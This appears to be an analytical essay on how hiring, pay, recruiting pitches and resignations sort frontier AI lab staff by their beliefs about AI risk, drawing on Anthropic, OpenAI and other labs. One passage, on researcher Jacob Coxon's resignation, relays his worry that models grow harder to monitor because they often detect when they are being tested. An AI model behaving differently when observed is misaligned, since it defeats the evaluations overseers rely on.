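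The stock question tests how people weigh their own money against a decision made for safety. Their risk estimate matters only indirectly. Someone who thinks AI is harmless would see no point in giving up money for safety, but someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% might accept the loss out of loyalty or because they are already rich, while someone who puts it at 30% might still dread losing their savings.

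One applicant wrote on Blind, "I was honest and said no, I would not be happy", adding that they wanted to do the most good while building a business that could sustain itself. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". It isn't clear whether Anthropic rejected this person. Someone with any view of catastrophic risk could have given this answer, so if it counted against the applicant, the interviewer was penalising an ordinary feeling about money, or perhaps the candour. Anyone who reads the post before their own interview has a good reason to answer differently.

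Many applicants pay for private coaching to prepare, spending $4,600 on average, according to Bloomberg. Aline Lerner, who founded one of the coaching companies, said a few thousand dollars makes sense if it raises your salary by $200,000. Exponent warns clients against "pure enthusiasm" about AI that ignores its risks, and notes that interviewers seem to value vulnerability. Kevin Landucci, a career coach, advises people to show real discomfort when they discuss an ethical dilemma. He also tells them to choose a dilemma that would make a person hesitate but didn't threaten the foundations of the company they worked for, such as a disputed decision about user data. An accelerationist who followed this advice could sound thoughtful about risk in an interview.

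The coaching market doesn't show that most candidates are faking their views, because some of the money must go on the technical rounds, and people who have worried about AI for years also get nervous and want to practise. Answers to long follow-up questions are harder to rehearse than opening answers. Landucci says that well-argued criticism of Anthropic helps a candidate, so praising the mission is not enough, but a coach can help a client prepare a criticism too.

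Anthropic has sometimes asked recruits for a financial commitment. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), a former employee recalls that a recruiter in 2022 asked him to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had done. He found it slightly ambiguous whether the job depended on his agreeing, and he agreed. A person who intends to keep such a pledge gives up a lot by making it, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an opinion about a hypothetical crash in the stock. But it is evidence of generosity, and people can be generous without being afraid of AI.

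The interview is probably best at screening out people who openly dismiss the dangers or are open about wanting the money. It is likely much worse at distinguishing people who are worried from people who can discuss the worries sensibly. A lab could test this by collecting applicants' risk estimates anonymously beforehand and checking whether, among people with similar technical scores, the more worried ones passed more often. No lab appears to have published such a comparison.

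### Does screening still work after rapid growth?

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to The Undercover Recruiter's *How to Get a Job at Anthropic in 2027*, which takes the figures from the company's filing for its stock market listing. Even if everyone employed at the end of 2024 had stayed, 82% of the staff would have been there for less than two years.

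The early staff also differed in how much they worried about AI risk. Vendrov, who joined an office of about forty people in late 2022, remembers someone saying at lunch that they were all there because they worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the subject changed. Vendrov was writing from memory almost four years later, but his story suggests that worry was the norm and that at least one person who didn't share it had passed the interview.

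As a company grows, the same interview can produce a very different staff because different people apply. Suppose interviewers pass 80% of applicants who are worried about an AI catastrophe and 40% of equally skilled applicants who aren't. If 80 of every 100 applicants are worried, 64 of them pass, along with 8 of the others, so 89% of those who pass are worried. If only 20 in 100 are worried, 16 of them pass, along with 32 of the others, and the worried share falls to 33%. If coaching raises the pass rate of the unworried to 70%, the worried share drops to 22%, barely above the 20% among applicants. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's applicant pool has widened since it recruited mainly from the AI safety community.

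The jobs have also changed. In August 2026 Anthropic was advertising more than 500 positions, including about 90 in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Anthropic asks for "a genuine interest in the mission" in non-technical roles, but a salesperson may meet that standard without ever having thought about estimates of AI risk.

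The interviewers may be changing too, since employees can interview applicants after 30 days. If people tend to favour candidates like themselves, as Jackson and colleagues argued, each group of hires may choose a next group slightly further from the founders' views. The training is presumably meant to prevent this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in February 2026 that he himself spends a third of his time, perhaps 40%, on keeping the company's culture good (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

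### Pay and the share listing

In 2021 Anthropic was a new company with a safety team but no product, so belief in the mission was probably a major reason people joined. By August 2026 it was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, excluding equity. When it listed its shares in November, at $83 each, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million. An estimated 598 employees, not counting the founders, held more than $100 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*). Early employees presumably raise the average stake considerably, but pay on this scale would still appeal to people who have no opinion about AI risk.

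The attraction of a quick fortune was probably strongest shortly before the listing. Axios reported in August that some researchers wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before either company went public. People who join now receive shares at the market price, so they have less reason to expect an enormous gain. But they can also see every day how much money a cautious decision has cost them, which makes the stock question less hypothetical than it was.

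In two articles that August, Axios cited a source familiar with the matter as saying that Amodei was concerned that new hires were coming for the money rather than the mission, or questioned their reasons for joining. The engineer Gergely Orosz found this complaint strange because Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other lab, as The Next Web noted. Amodei's public account is more positive. He wrote in November that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Both accounts could be true of a staff this large. But few people would tell their new chief executive that they came for the money, so his private doubts, if accurately reported, are probably more informative than his public account.

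Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. New hires with different beliefs could cause that, but so could commercial pressure on the original staff.

Someone who joins a lab for the money may still worry about AI. A recruit in 2026 could have read far more about catastrophic risk than most engineers had in 2021, and could think the risk is high without ever having met an effective altruist. Later hires are therefore likely to have more varied views than the first hundred employees, and are probably less worried on average, but nobody has published figures to confirm this.

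Some people want the money because of their beliefs about AI. Axios found researchers who feared that AI would soon automate much of their work and wanted to be paid while their skills were still scarce. These researchers would share the early employees' belief that very powerful AI is close, even if they had little interest in the mission.

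## Why do some people who fear AI join a lab while others refuse?

Someone who fears an AI catastrophe and has an offer from a frontier lab needs to compare two risks: the chance of catastrophe if she takes the job, and the chance if she turns it down and does the most useful thing she can elsewhere. Her overall risk estimate mostly cancels out, because nearly all of the danger exists whichever she chooses. The comparison depends on three much smaller quantities. Joining makes a catastrophe less likely if

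risk her work removes at the lab − risk she adds by strengthening the lab > risk she would remove elsewhere

where she measures both terms on the left against whoever the lab would hire in her place.

Suppose Maya and Tom are safety researchers who both put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Each expects their safety work to lower that chance by 30 in a million at a lab, or by 10 in a million at a non-profit. They disagree only about how much risk they would add by helping the lab build dangerous systems sooner. Maya thinks she would add 10 in a million, leaving a net reduction of 20, so she joins the lab. Tom thinks he would add 30, which would cancel the benefit, so he joins the non-profit. No survey of risk estimates could detect a disagreement this small. But 10 out of every million people in the world is about 80,000 people, so both can feel that the choice matters enormously.

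Lab jobs also offer money, skills and influence. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, which advises people who want to do good, treats these partly as ways of doing more good later. A well-paid engineer can donate, and someone who gained skills at a lab may do better safety work afterwards. The guide warns that the pay can keep people in a job after they think they should leave, although Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios. Many candidates probably can't tell whether joining would raise or lower the risk, so the salary and the quality of the colleagues may decide whether they join.

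### The case for joining

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he puts the probability that AI will destroy humanity's entire future in the double digits and thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try. He joined because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. The work of designing Claude's character suited his background as a philosopher who had spent years writing about AI risk, and he expected to learn a lot from seeing his subject up close.

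He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier company can study the most capable models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation, and he feels worse about a world without Anthropic. He adds that a fair comparison has to include what all its staff would otherwise be doing. But he does not think Anthropic's overall effect decides whether he should work there, since one person's work can do good inside a company that does harm overall. A lab's safety staff may therefore include people who doubt that the lab should exist.

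Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in early 2025, defended the company's part in the race that July in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He mostly disagrees with the many worried people who picture AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to slow down but is afraid to do so alone. If they were right, joining the race would be like littering, which is wrong because everyone would be better off if nobody did it. But Karnofsky thinks too many developers don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. If everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, he expects progress would slow slightly and the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the delay, but thinks the world would lose more than it gained.

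Karnofsky thinks the loss would be a competitive company that tries to make safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy, uses a reputation for responsibility to attract staff, and tells the world what its models can do. He has a large financial interest in this view because he is married to Anthropic's president. He pointed out that a non-profit's main advantage is its independence, which he could not offer anyway. A candidate without such ties would give up more independence by joining.

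The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the prisoner's dilemma might have been a better description when there were only two or three leading labs and all their leaders were fairly anxious. Karnofsky agreed that a mass withdrawal would have slowed AI more ten years ago, but he thought safety researchers could not have done much with the extra time then. A critic could add that worried people founded several of today's labs and so helped create the crowded race that now serves as a reason to join.

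### The case for refusing

Some people in AI safety advise every engineer who asks not to join a frontier lab. Their main argument is that a frontier lab exists to make AI more powerful and puts far more effort into that than into safety, so anything useful its safety researchers discover will also help it build dangerous systems sooner. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers developed it to make models do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into products that millions of people would use.

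People who refuse also argue that joining would not bring the benefits candidates hope for. A lab can keep its most alarming information among senior staff, so a new recruit may never see anything worth reporting, and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. They say that a newcomer cannot slow a company down against its investors' wishes, and that nobody needs a lab job to become good at machine learning, because the labs hire only people who are good at it already.

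Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, objects even to jobs that involve only safety. He argues that a safety researcher at a lab adds to the danger even if all her own research is good. He doubts that safety researchers can ever catch up with engineers who keep making the systems more complicated and connecting them to more things. He also argues that managers can move a safety researcher onto other work, leaving her to comply or quit, and that a visible safety team helps a lab lobby politicians, reassure customers and recruit idealistic people to make its models more powerful.

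Ellen was calling for something like a boycott. He argued that if 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending lab jobs, a whole community would see that the labs had not kept their side of the bargain, and he would rather have "less talented sketchy-looking people" fill the posts. Maya and Tom's comparison leaves out the effect on other people, which is how a boycott works. Karnofsky's thought experiment responds directly to the boycott argument. He considered what would happen if every worried person stayed away from the labs, and he still preferred that they join. The two men disagree about how the public and politicians would react to a mass refusal, which nobody has tried.

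### How each side answers the other

Some critics think worried people should work on slowing or halting AI development, and can do so better from outside the labs. Carlsmith supports such restraint, but answers that most versions of it only provide more time, so somebody also has to learn how to make frontier systems safe. He adds that labs can help with restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger. He joined Anthropic despite conceding that it already employs a worrying proportion of the people who work on AI safety, which could lead to groupthink. To protect his freedom to write, he arranged to need Anthropic's approval only for pieces about his work there. One reader asked why he would accept shares that could lose value if he judged a model unsafe. Carlsmith had written that he would try to stay financially comfortable with leaving and with the shares losing value, but that some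 risk of bias remained.

A popular defence of joining is that someone else will take the job if you don't. One commenter told Ellen that this person would probably be less skilled and less worried about safety, and that the lab would advertise its safety work either way. The commenter thought worried people should probably even take jobs making models more capable, because colleagues find it harder to dismiss a frightened engineer than someone whose whole job is safety. 80,000 Hours considers the argument weak. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of talent, so an extra good candidate lets them do more work. A candidate who relies on the argument also has to assume that her replacement would build the same systems but push less for caution, when the replacement might have done the same safety research too.

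Much of this stems from disagreement about how hard the technical problem is. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, an essay by a critic of Anthropic, recounts a conversation with Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works there. The critic gave a 15% chance that making superintelligence safe would require a pause of ten years or more, while Hatfield-Dodds gave about 5%. They agreed that the difference mattered. The critic granted that someone who sincerely believed 5% could reasonably wonder whether to worry more about people misusing AI, but suspected that Anthropic's staff had biased reasons for the lower figure.

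Beliefs about whether joining a lab helps are related to beliefs about risk. Someone who thinks safety is a research problem that a few good years could solve has a reason to join a lab, where the best models are. Someone who thinks only a long halt would work will see research at a lab as close to useless and the lab as the obstacle. Two people who disagree about this could still give the same risk estimate, because the one who is optimistic about research might be more worried about misuse or war. But people who think catastrophe is almost certain unless everyone stops will usually hold the second view, so people with the highest risk estimates should refuse more often than people with moderately high ones.

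80,000 Hours has moved closer to the critics' position but doesn't fully share it. In June 2023, it thought broad advances in AI's capabilities were probably harmful, but that many jobs contributing to them, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. It had asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about catastrophe should be open to such jobs, and the 11 who answered gave a range of views. In February 2024, Benjamin Hilton, who wrote that first version of the advice, told Ellen that joining a lab could be the best next step for some readers, even in a job unrelated to safety.

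The organisation began revising the guide that May. Arden Koehler (2024), who posted the new version of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, explained that the past year's events had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about these jobs. OpenAI's board had tried and failed to fire Sam Altman, and several senior safety researchers had resigned, citing a lack of support. The revised guide says that the vast majority of lab jobs probably speed up progress towards dangerous systems. It advises readers to avoid most of them, including jobs in sales, communications and human resources, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about its influence on the world. Its overall verdict is "it's complicated", as in the earlier version, and it still ranks some safety, security and policy jobs at labs among the most useful anywhere.

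These advocates are not fully independent of each other. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker that is 80,000 Hours' largest funder, and Carlsmith worked at that grant-maker for almost seven years. Their agreement that joining a lab can help is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had no such ties.

### Whom does a safety pitch lose?

A lab that presents itself as frightened of AI can lose both the least worried candidates, who think the danger is fanciful, and the most worried, who think the work is indefensible. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could affect who applies from a pool of 1,000 qualified people in two cases. In both, 5% of the unworried and 30% of the moderately worried apply. In one case 30% of the most worried also apply, and in the other none do.

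| Risk estimate | Qualified people | Applicants if the most frightened apply | Applicants if the most frightened refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 30 | 30 |
| 15% | 300 | 90 | 90 |
| 60% | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Average estimate | 11% | 21% | 11.5% |

If the most frightened refuse, the applicants' average level of worry is almost the same as the whole pool's, even though three-quarters of applicants are moderately worried, compared with 30% of the pool. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that beliefs had no effect on who applied. The sorting would show up in the spread of answers, which would be much narrower among applicants.

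Some people who are very worried about AI join labs anyway. Karnofsky gives humanity roughly even odds if it stays as reckless as it is now, and he works at Anthropic. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, his impression was that he was substantially more worried about AI systems pursuing unintended goals than its typical leader or employee. That would fit with Anthropic drawing its staff mainly from people with moderate levels of worry, but it is one man's impression, formed before he started work there. Nobody seems to have counted the people who turn down labs on principle, and counting them is hard because most would never apply.

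The choice also depends on the job. A worried person who follows 80,000 Hours' current advice might take a job on a safety or security team but refuse one in sales at the same company. Less worried people have no reason to make that distinction. A lab could therefore have a very worried safety team and much calmer staff elsewhere, and its average level of worry would depend mostly on the size of the safety team. Slowing down would also change the mix of staff. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic slowed down, its rivals would find it easier to recruit people who want to be at the frontier and win.

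### The unilateralist's curse

People who found or join a lab for the good of the world have usually judged that doing so will help. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave a reason to distrust such judgements, even when everyone involved is well-meaning. Their argument resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, noted that the losing bidders may include everyone else in the world with any interest in the item.

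Suppose *N* people could each carry out a risky act alone. The act has a true value for the world, which nobody knows. Each person estimates that value independently, with a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. They all care only about the common good, and each will act if their estimate is above zero.

Now suppose the act is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person will wrongly go ahead only if their error is greater than +1, which has a probability *p* of about 16%. The world escapes harm only if all *N* people avoid this mistake, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

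1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The chance that at least one person acts is 16% for one person, about 50% for four and 82% for ten. A larger group's average estimate would tend to be more accurate, but the most enthusiastic person can act without the others. Everyone who acts has overestimated the value by more than 1, and by about 1.5 on average, so they typically believe they are doing half a unit of good while they do a whole unit of harm.

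A person can correct for this by asking what the act would be worth if everyone else able to do it had decided against it. In one version of the model, where good and bad acts are equally common, each of two people should act only if they estimate the act's value to be above 0.54, and each of four only if they estimate it to be above 1. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest sharing information, voting or deferring to existing institutions. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety together.

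Founding a lab fits the model of the unilateralist's curse fairly well. A few people with money and talent can do it without the consent of everyone who would bear the risk, and many others who could have done it did not. If starting a frontier lab was a bad idea in 2010 or 2015, the curse helps explain why somebody with good intentions was likely to start one anyway. The fit is not exact, because Bostrom and colleagues assume that an act has the same value whoever does it, while the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought it mattered a lot who built AGI. But founders can also overestimate their own trustworthiness, so the correction still applies. The decisions weren't independent either. Anthropic's founders had worked together for years, and people who talk mainly to those who agree with them are unlikely to notice a mistake they share.

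Bostrom and colleagues point out that if only those able to carry out an act may vote on it, the vote leaves out people who could have gained that ability but didn't because they thought the act was wrong. A poll of frontier lab staff on whether to build superintelligence would have this flaw. The unilateralist's curse can also work in the opposite direction when a plan needs everyone's agreement, since one person who undervalues the plan can block it. For example, one lab could block a voluntary pause that required every lab to stop.

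*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its case partly on the original paper's concession that history does not clearly favour conformity. Much of what people now call progress began with someone who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that some excess boldness was useful. Neither point settles whether founding an AI lab was a mistake. The curse is a reason for founders to trust their own optimism less, but some acts are still worth doing after that adjustment.

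The model fits taking a job at a lab less well, because one engineer's acceptance doesn't trigger anything by itself, the effects of thousands of such decisions add up, and the lab has to want the person. But the model's reasoning about errors still applies. If people join when they think they can help and refuse when they don't, those who join will on average overestimate how much they help and those who refuse will underestimate it, whether or not joining is a good idea. Agreement within either camp is therefore weak evidence that the camp is right.

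In its first guide, 80,000 Hours told readers "Don't be a unilateralist" and advised them to discuss any lab job with other people first. Its current guide warns that a lab's employees are "selected for their belief in the company's decisions", so a candidate who consults only them will get a biased picture of how useful the lab's work is. She would learn more by also talking to people who turned down the same offer. Employees could overrate the work's usefulness whether their average risk estimate was too high, too low or about right.

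## Who leaves, and does that make the remaining staff more alike?

A recruit who joined a lab to make AI safer may decide after a year that she can't. If she resigns while her less worried colleagues stay, the lab's average risk estimate falls even though nobody has changed their estimate. If the least worried people resign instead, the average rises. If both the most and the least worried people leave, the average may barely change while the range of opinion narrows.

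### Evaporative cooling

The best-known argument about how departures affect a group's beliefs comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In a 2007 essay, *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, he tried to explain why cults sometimes become more fanatical after events prove them wrong. Yudkowsky thought that the members with the most doubts leave, and that the zealots then have fewer people to argue with them and hold them back. He compared this to cooling a trapped gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of the atoms that remain.

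When doubters leave a group, its average belief shifts immediately through selection. The remaining believers then hear mostly from each other, and that influence may make them more extreme.

Psychologists had usually explained such cases by saying that people who have given up jobs and friends for a belief can't bear to admit a mistake. That explanation draws heavily on *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger and two colleagues about a small group that expected a great flood and a rescue by flying saucer. The case looks weaker now than it did in 2007, because Thomas Kelly argued in 2025, using archival papers on the study, that most of the group soon gave up the belief and that the researchers had misdescribed what happened. Yudkowsky's mechanism doesn't depend on that group, but cults may become more fanatical after a failure less often than he assumed.

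At a frontier lab, who counts as a doubter depends on what most of the staff believe. At Anthropic in 2022, a doubter would have been an engineer who thought the talk of extinction was overblown, and losing such people would have left the worried staff with nobody to tell them they were exaggerating. At a lab where most people are unworried, the doubters are the frightened ones, and everyone else becomes more comfortable when they leave. The analogy to evaporative cooling fits this second case better than it fits a cult, because the most frightened staff leave just as the hottest atoms escape.

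### OpenAI's safety staff in 2024

The clearest example of worried people leaving a lab is from OpenAI. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained that he had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month.

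Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022, resigned in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly once it was close to AGI. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, moved to Anthropic in August to concentrate on alignment, although he said OpenAI had supported such work. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October after six years because he wanted to be more independent and publish more freely. OpenAI then broke up his team.

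Kokotajlo estimated that August that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term dangers of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He thought they had given up individually, without coordinating. The loss of nearly half a team within months is strong evidence of differential attrition, because nothing suggests that the rest of OpenAI was shrinking. But the company had more than a thousand employees, so 14 departures can't have changed its employees' average estimate of the risk much. The departures probably had more effect on what the remaining staff heard at work. Sutskever and Leike had hired people and argued with other executives over computing power, and someone who joined in 2025 would have met fewer senior colleagues who shared their fears.

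OpenAI also made it costly for people to explain why they had left. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to forfeit about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists exposed it, and he kept his shares. Some people who left earlier may have had similar reasons for leaving but signed, so the known cases from before May 2024 probably understate the true number.

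### Departures in 2025 and 2026

The safety researchers who have left OpenAI since then gave more varied reasons. Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left, and said the pace of AI development terrified him. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress, left around the end of that year and also went to Anthropic. Zoë Hitzig resigned in February 2026, on the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and criticised the company in the *New York Times*. Objecting to advertising in a chatbot doesn't require believing that AI could cause human extinction. That month OpenAI also disbanded its "mission alignment" team and moved its six or seven members to other jobs in the company.

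Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in the same week as Hitzig left OpenAI. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that he had worked there since 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team since the company created it in early 2025. He had studied why chatbots flatter people and had developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. His letter described a world "in peril" from several connected crises, including AI, and he planned to study poetry. The letter is too vague to show whether he gave up on Anthropic out of worry, though the company's critics can read it that way.

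Six of xAI's twelve founders had left by mid-February 2026, but only Igor Babuschkin's departure had an obvious connection to the dangers of AI. He left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research, among other things, and he was friendly about the company when he left. Greg Yang stepped back because he had Lyme disease, Kyle Kosic returned to OpenAI, and Christian Szegedy joined a start-up. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, the last of the six to leave, didn't give safety as a reason.

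Meta has lost people from the opposite end of the range. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, left around the end of 2025 after twelve years to start a company that would build AI with a better grasp of the physical world. He was sceptical of large language models, and Meta had just invested heavily in them. Researchers who agreed with him had less reason to stay under Alexandr Wang. Meta had also cut about 600 jobs from its AI division of several thousand people in October 2025, though layoffs reflect the employer's preferences more than the employees'. The remaining staff may therefore expect powerful AI sooner, which would if anything raise Meta's average risk estimate slightly, whereas the 2024 departures from OpenAI would have lowered the average there.

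### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked on making models more capable through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and had never been a safety researcher.

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself, but he thought their staffs differed. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". At Anthropic, he wrote, people understood the danger but felt they had to get there first because no rival would be as careful. According to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he considered Anthropic's efforts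 genuine but believed no company could responsibly build superhuman AI unless governments intervened or the developers slowed down together.

He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually make it skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thought that his colleagues' fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped them justify pushing ahead. The models were getting harder to monitor, partly because they could often tell when someone was testing them. He finally quit because of this and the pressure to win.

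Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, most of them at OpenAI, and joined Anthropic in about May 2026. He told Axios that he had spent four months at Anthropic. That fits Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, which relays a Business Insider report that he joined OpenAI in 2023, worked there on the model GPT-4o and moved to Anthropic in 2026. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) wrongly gives him three years at Anthropic. The Associated Press story beneath it, which MPR News also carried as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), gives three years for the two companies together.

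His short stay is also why he gave up his shares. Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before any of their equity vests, or becomes theirs to keep. Coxon left two months short of that, while the company was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. He pointed out that he no longer gained anything by making Anthropic sound powerful. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised that company at least as harshly. Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, left after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

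Coxon was already worried about AI when he joined Anthropic, which he chose because he thought it more cautious than OpenAI. His worry may have come from his years at OpenAI or from something earlier. Four months at Anthropic gave him little time to form a new view of the future, and they seem mainly to have changed his mind about whether a careful lab was careful enough.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This was his own estimate, although The Korea Times' summary attributes it to Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes Hubinger as believing that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly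 on track" to find one. He thought the risk from current models was low.

Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger. Coxon left because he thought private companies should not be building this technology on their own, while Hubinger evidently thinks he can do more good by staying. If people like Coxon leave and people like Hubinger stay, Anthropic's average risk estimate could stay the same, but the staff would become more alike in believing their work makes the outcome better. Fewer people inside would argue that the company should stop.

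Coxon does not seem to think everyone who shares his fears should avoid the labs. At Stanford that November, he told students with technical skills that they had about a year to contribute at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over the research, according to *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026). He also accused the labs of paying lip service to a slowdown because they feared a mass exodus of staff. If he is right about their motives, the labs' public warnings help to retain worried employees as well as attract them. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is more than lip service but less than the government-enforced slowdown Coxon wants.

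### How many people leave?

Few of the hundreds of people who leave the labs publicly explain why. Journalists most often quote turnover figures from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers in its own database of more than 650 million professionals. It found that 80% of the people Anthropic had hired were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

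Anthropic's 80% retention figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic was tiny then. If the group had 150 people, the two-point lead over DeepMind would amount to three of them. Almost everyone who works at Anthropic now arrived later, so the figure describes the company's early believers, not its present staff. Even among those believers, one in five left within two years. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also notes that the small size and short history of Anthropic and OpenAI made their retention difficult to assess.

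Newer figures from Zeki, a company that analyses the market for technical talent, instead measure how many researchers and advanced engineers a lab hires relative to how many leave. Fortune (2026) published these ratios in August.

| Lab | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
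| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

DeepMind's ratio had been about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. The fall may be less alarming than it looks, because growth affects these ratios as much as loyalty does. Suppose two labs each start the year with 100 researchers and lose 10. The one that doubles in size has to hire 110 people, for a ratio of 11, while the one that grows by a tenth has to hire only 20, for a ratio of 2. Anthropic has grown extremely fast, so its high ratio is weak evidence of how content its researchers are.

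The ratios also vary by source. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all hiring engineers two to three times as fast as they were losing them. That is close to Zeki's figure for Meta but far below its figure of 22 for Anthropic. The two firms may define an engineer differently, and both infer job changes from incomplete records. SignalFire also invests in technology start-ups and has a commercial reason to publish striking rankings, although it has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI.

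None of the published figures are broken down by belief about AI risk, so even OpenAI's loss of about a third of its recruits within two years is not evidence that people with some beliefs leave at higher rates than others.

### Moves between labs

SignalFire's figures on moves between companies are a little more informative. In 2025 engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. If they moved because they feared AI risk, this would be large-scale sorting by belief. SignalFire expected some imbalance because Anthropic was the fashionable new company and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff for rivals to recruit from. It still found the size of the shift striking.

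The people who moved had many reasons, which a count of moves doesn't distinguish. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) mentions the company's commitment to safety, the autonomy it gives researchers, flexible working and the popularity of its Claude models with programmers. Leike clearly moved because of safety. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026. Fortune reported that he wrote that the next few years would be "especially formative" for language models and that he wanted to get back to research.

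A worried researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic does not change the average level of worry among frontier lab staff as a whole, but her move can lower the average at both companies. Suppose OpenAI's staff put the chance of catastrophe at 10% on average, Anthropic's staff put it at 20%, and she puts it at 15%. OpenAI's average falls because it loses someone more worried than average, and Anthropic's falls because it gains someone less worried than average. Nobody's estimate has changed, but anyone who compares a single lab's surveys from different years could mistake the drop for a change of mind.

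Moves out of the industry are harder to interpret. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, both hired staff from OpenAI, who went on building advanced AI. Murati had hired about 20 of them before she announced her company in February 2025, according to Nolan. Whether these people count as having left depends on which companies a researcher calls frontier labs, and a researcher comparing insiders with outsiders could easily put them in the wrong group.

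### Who turned down Meta?

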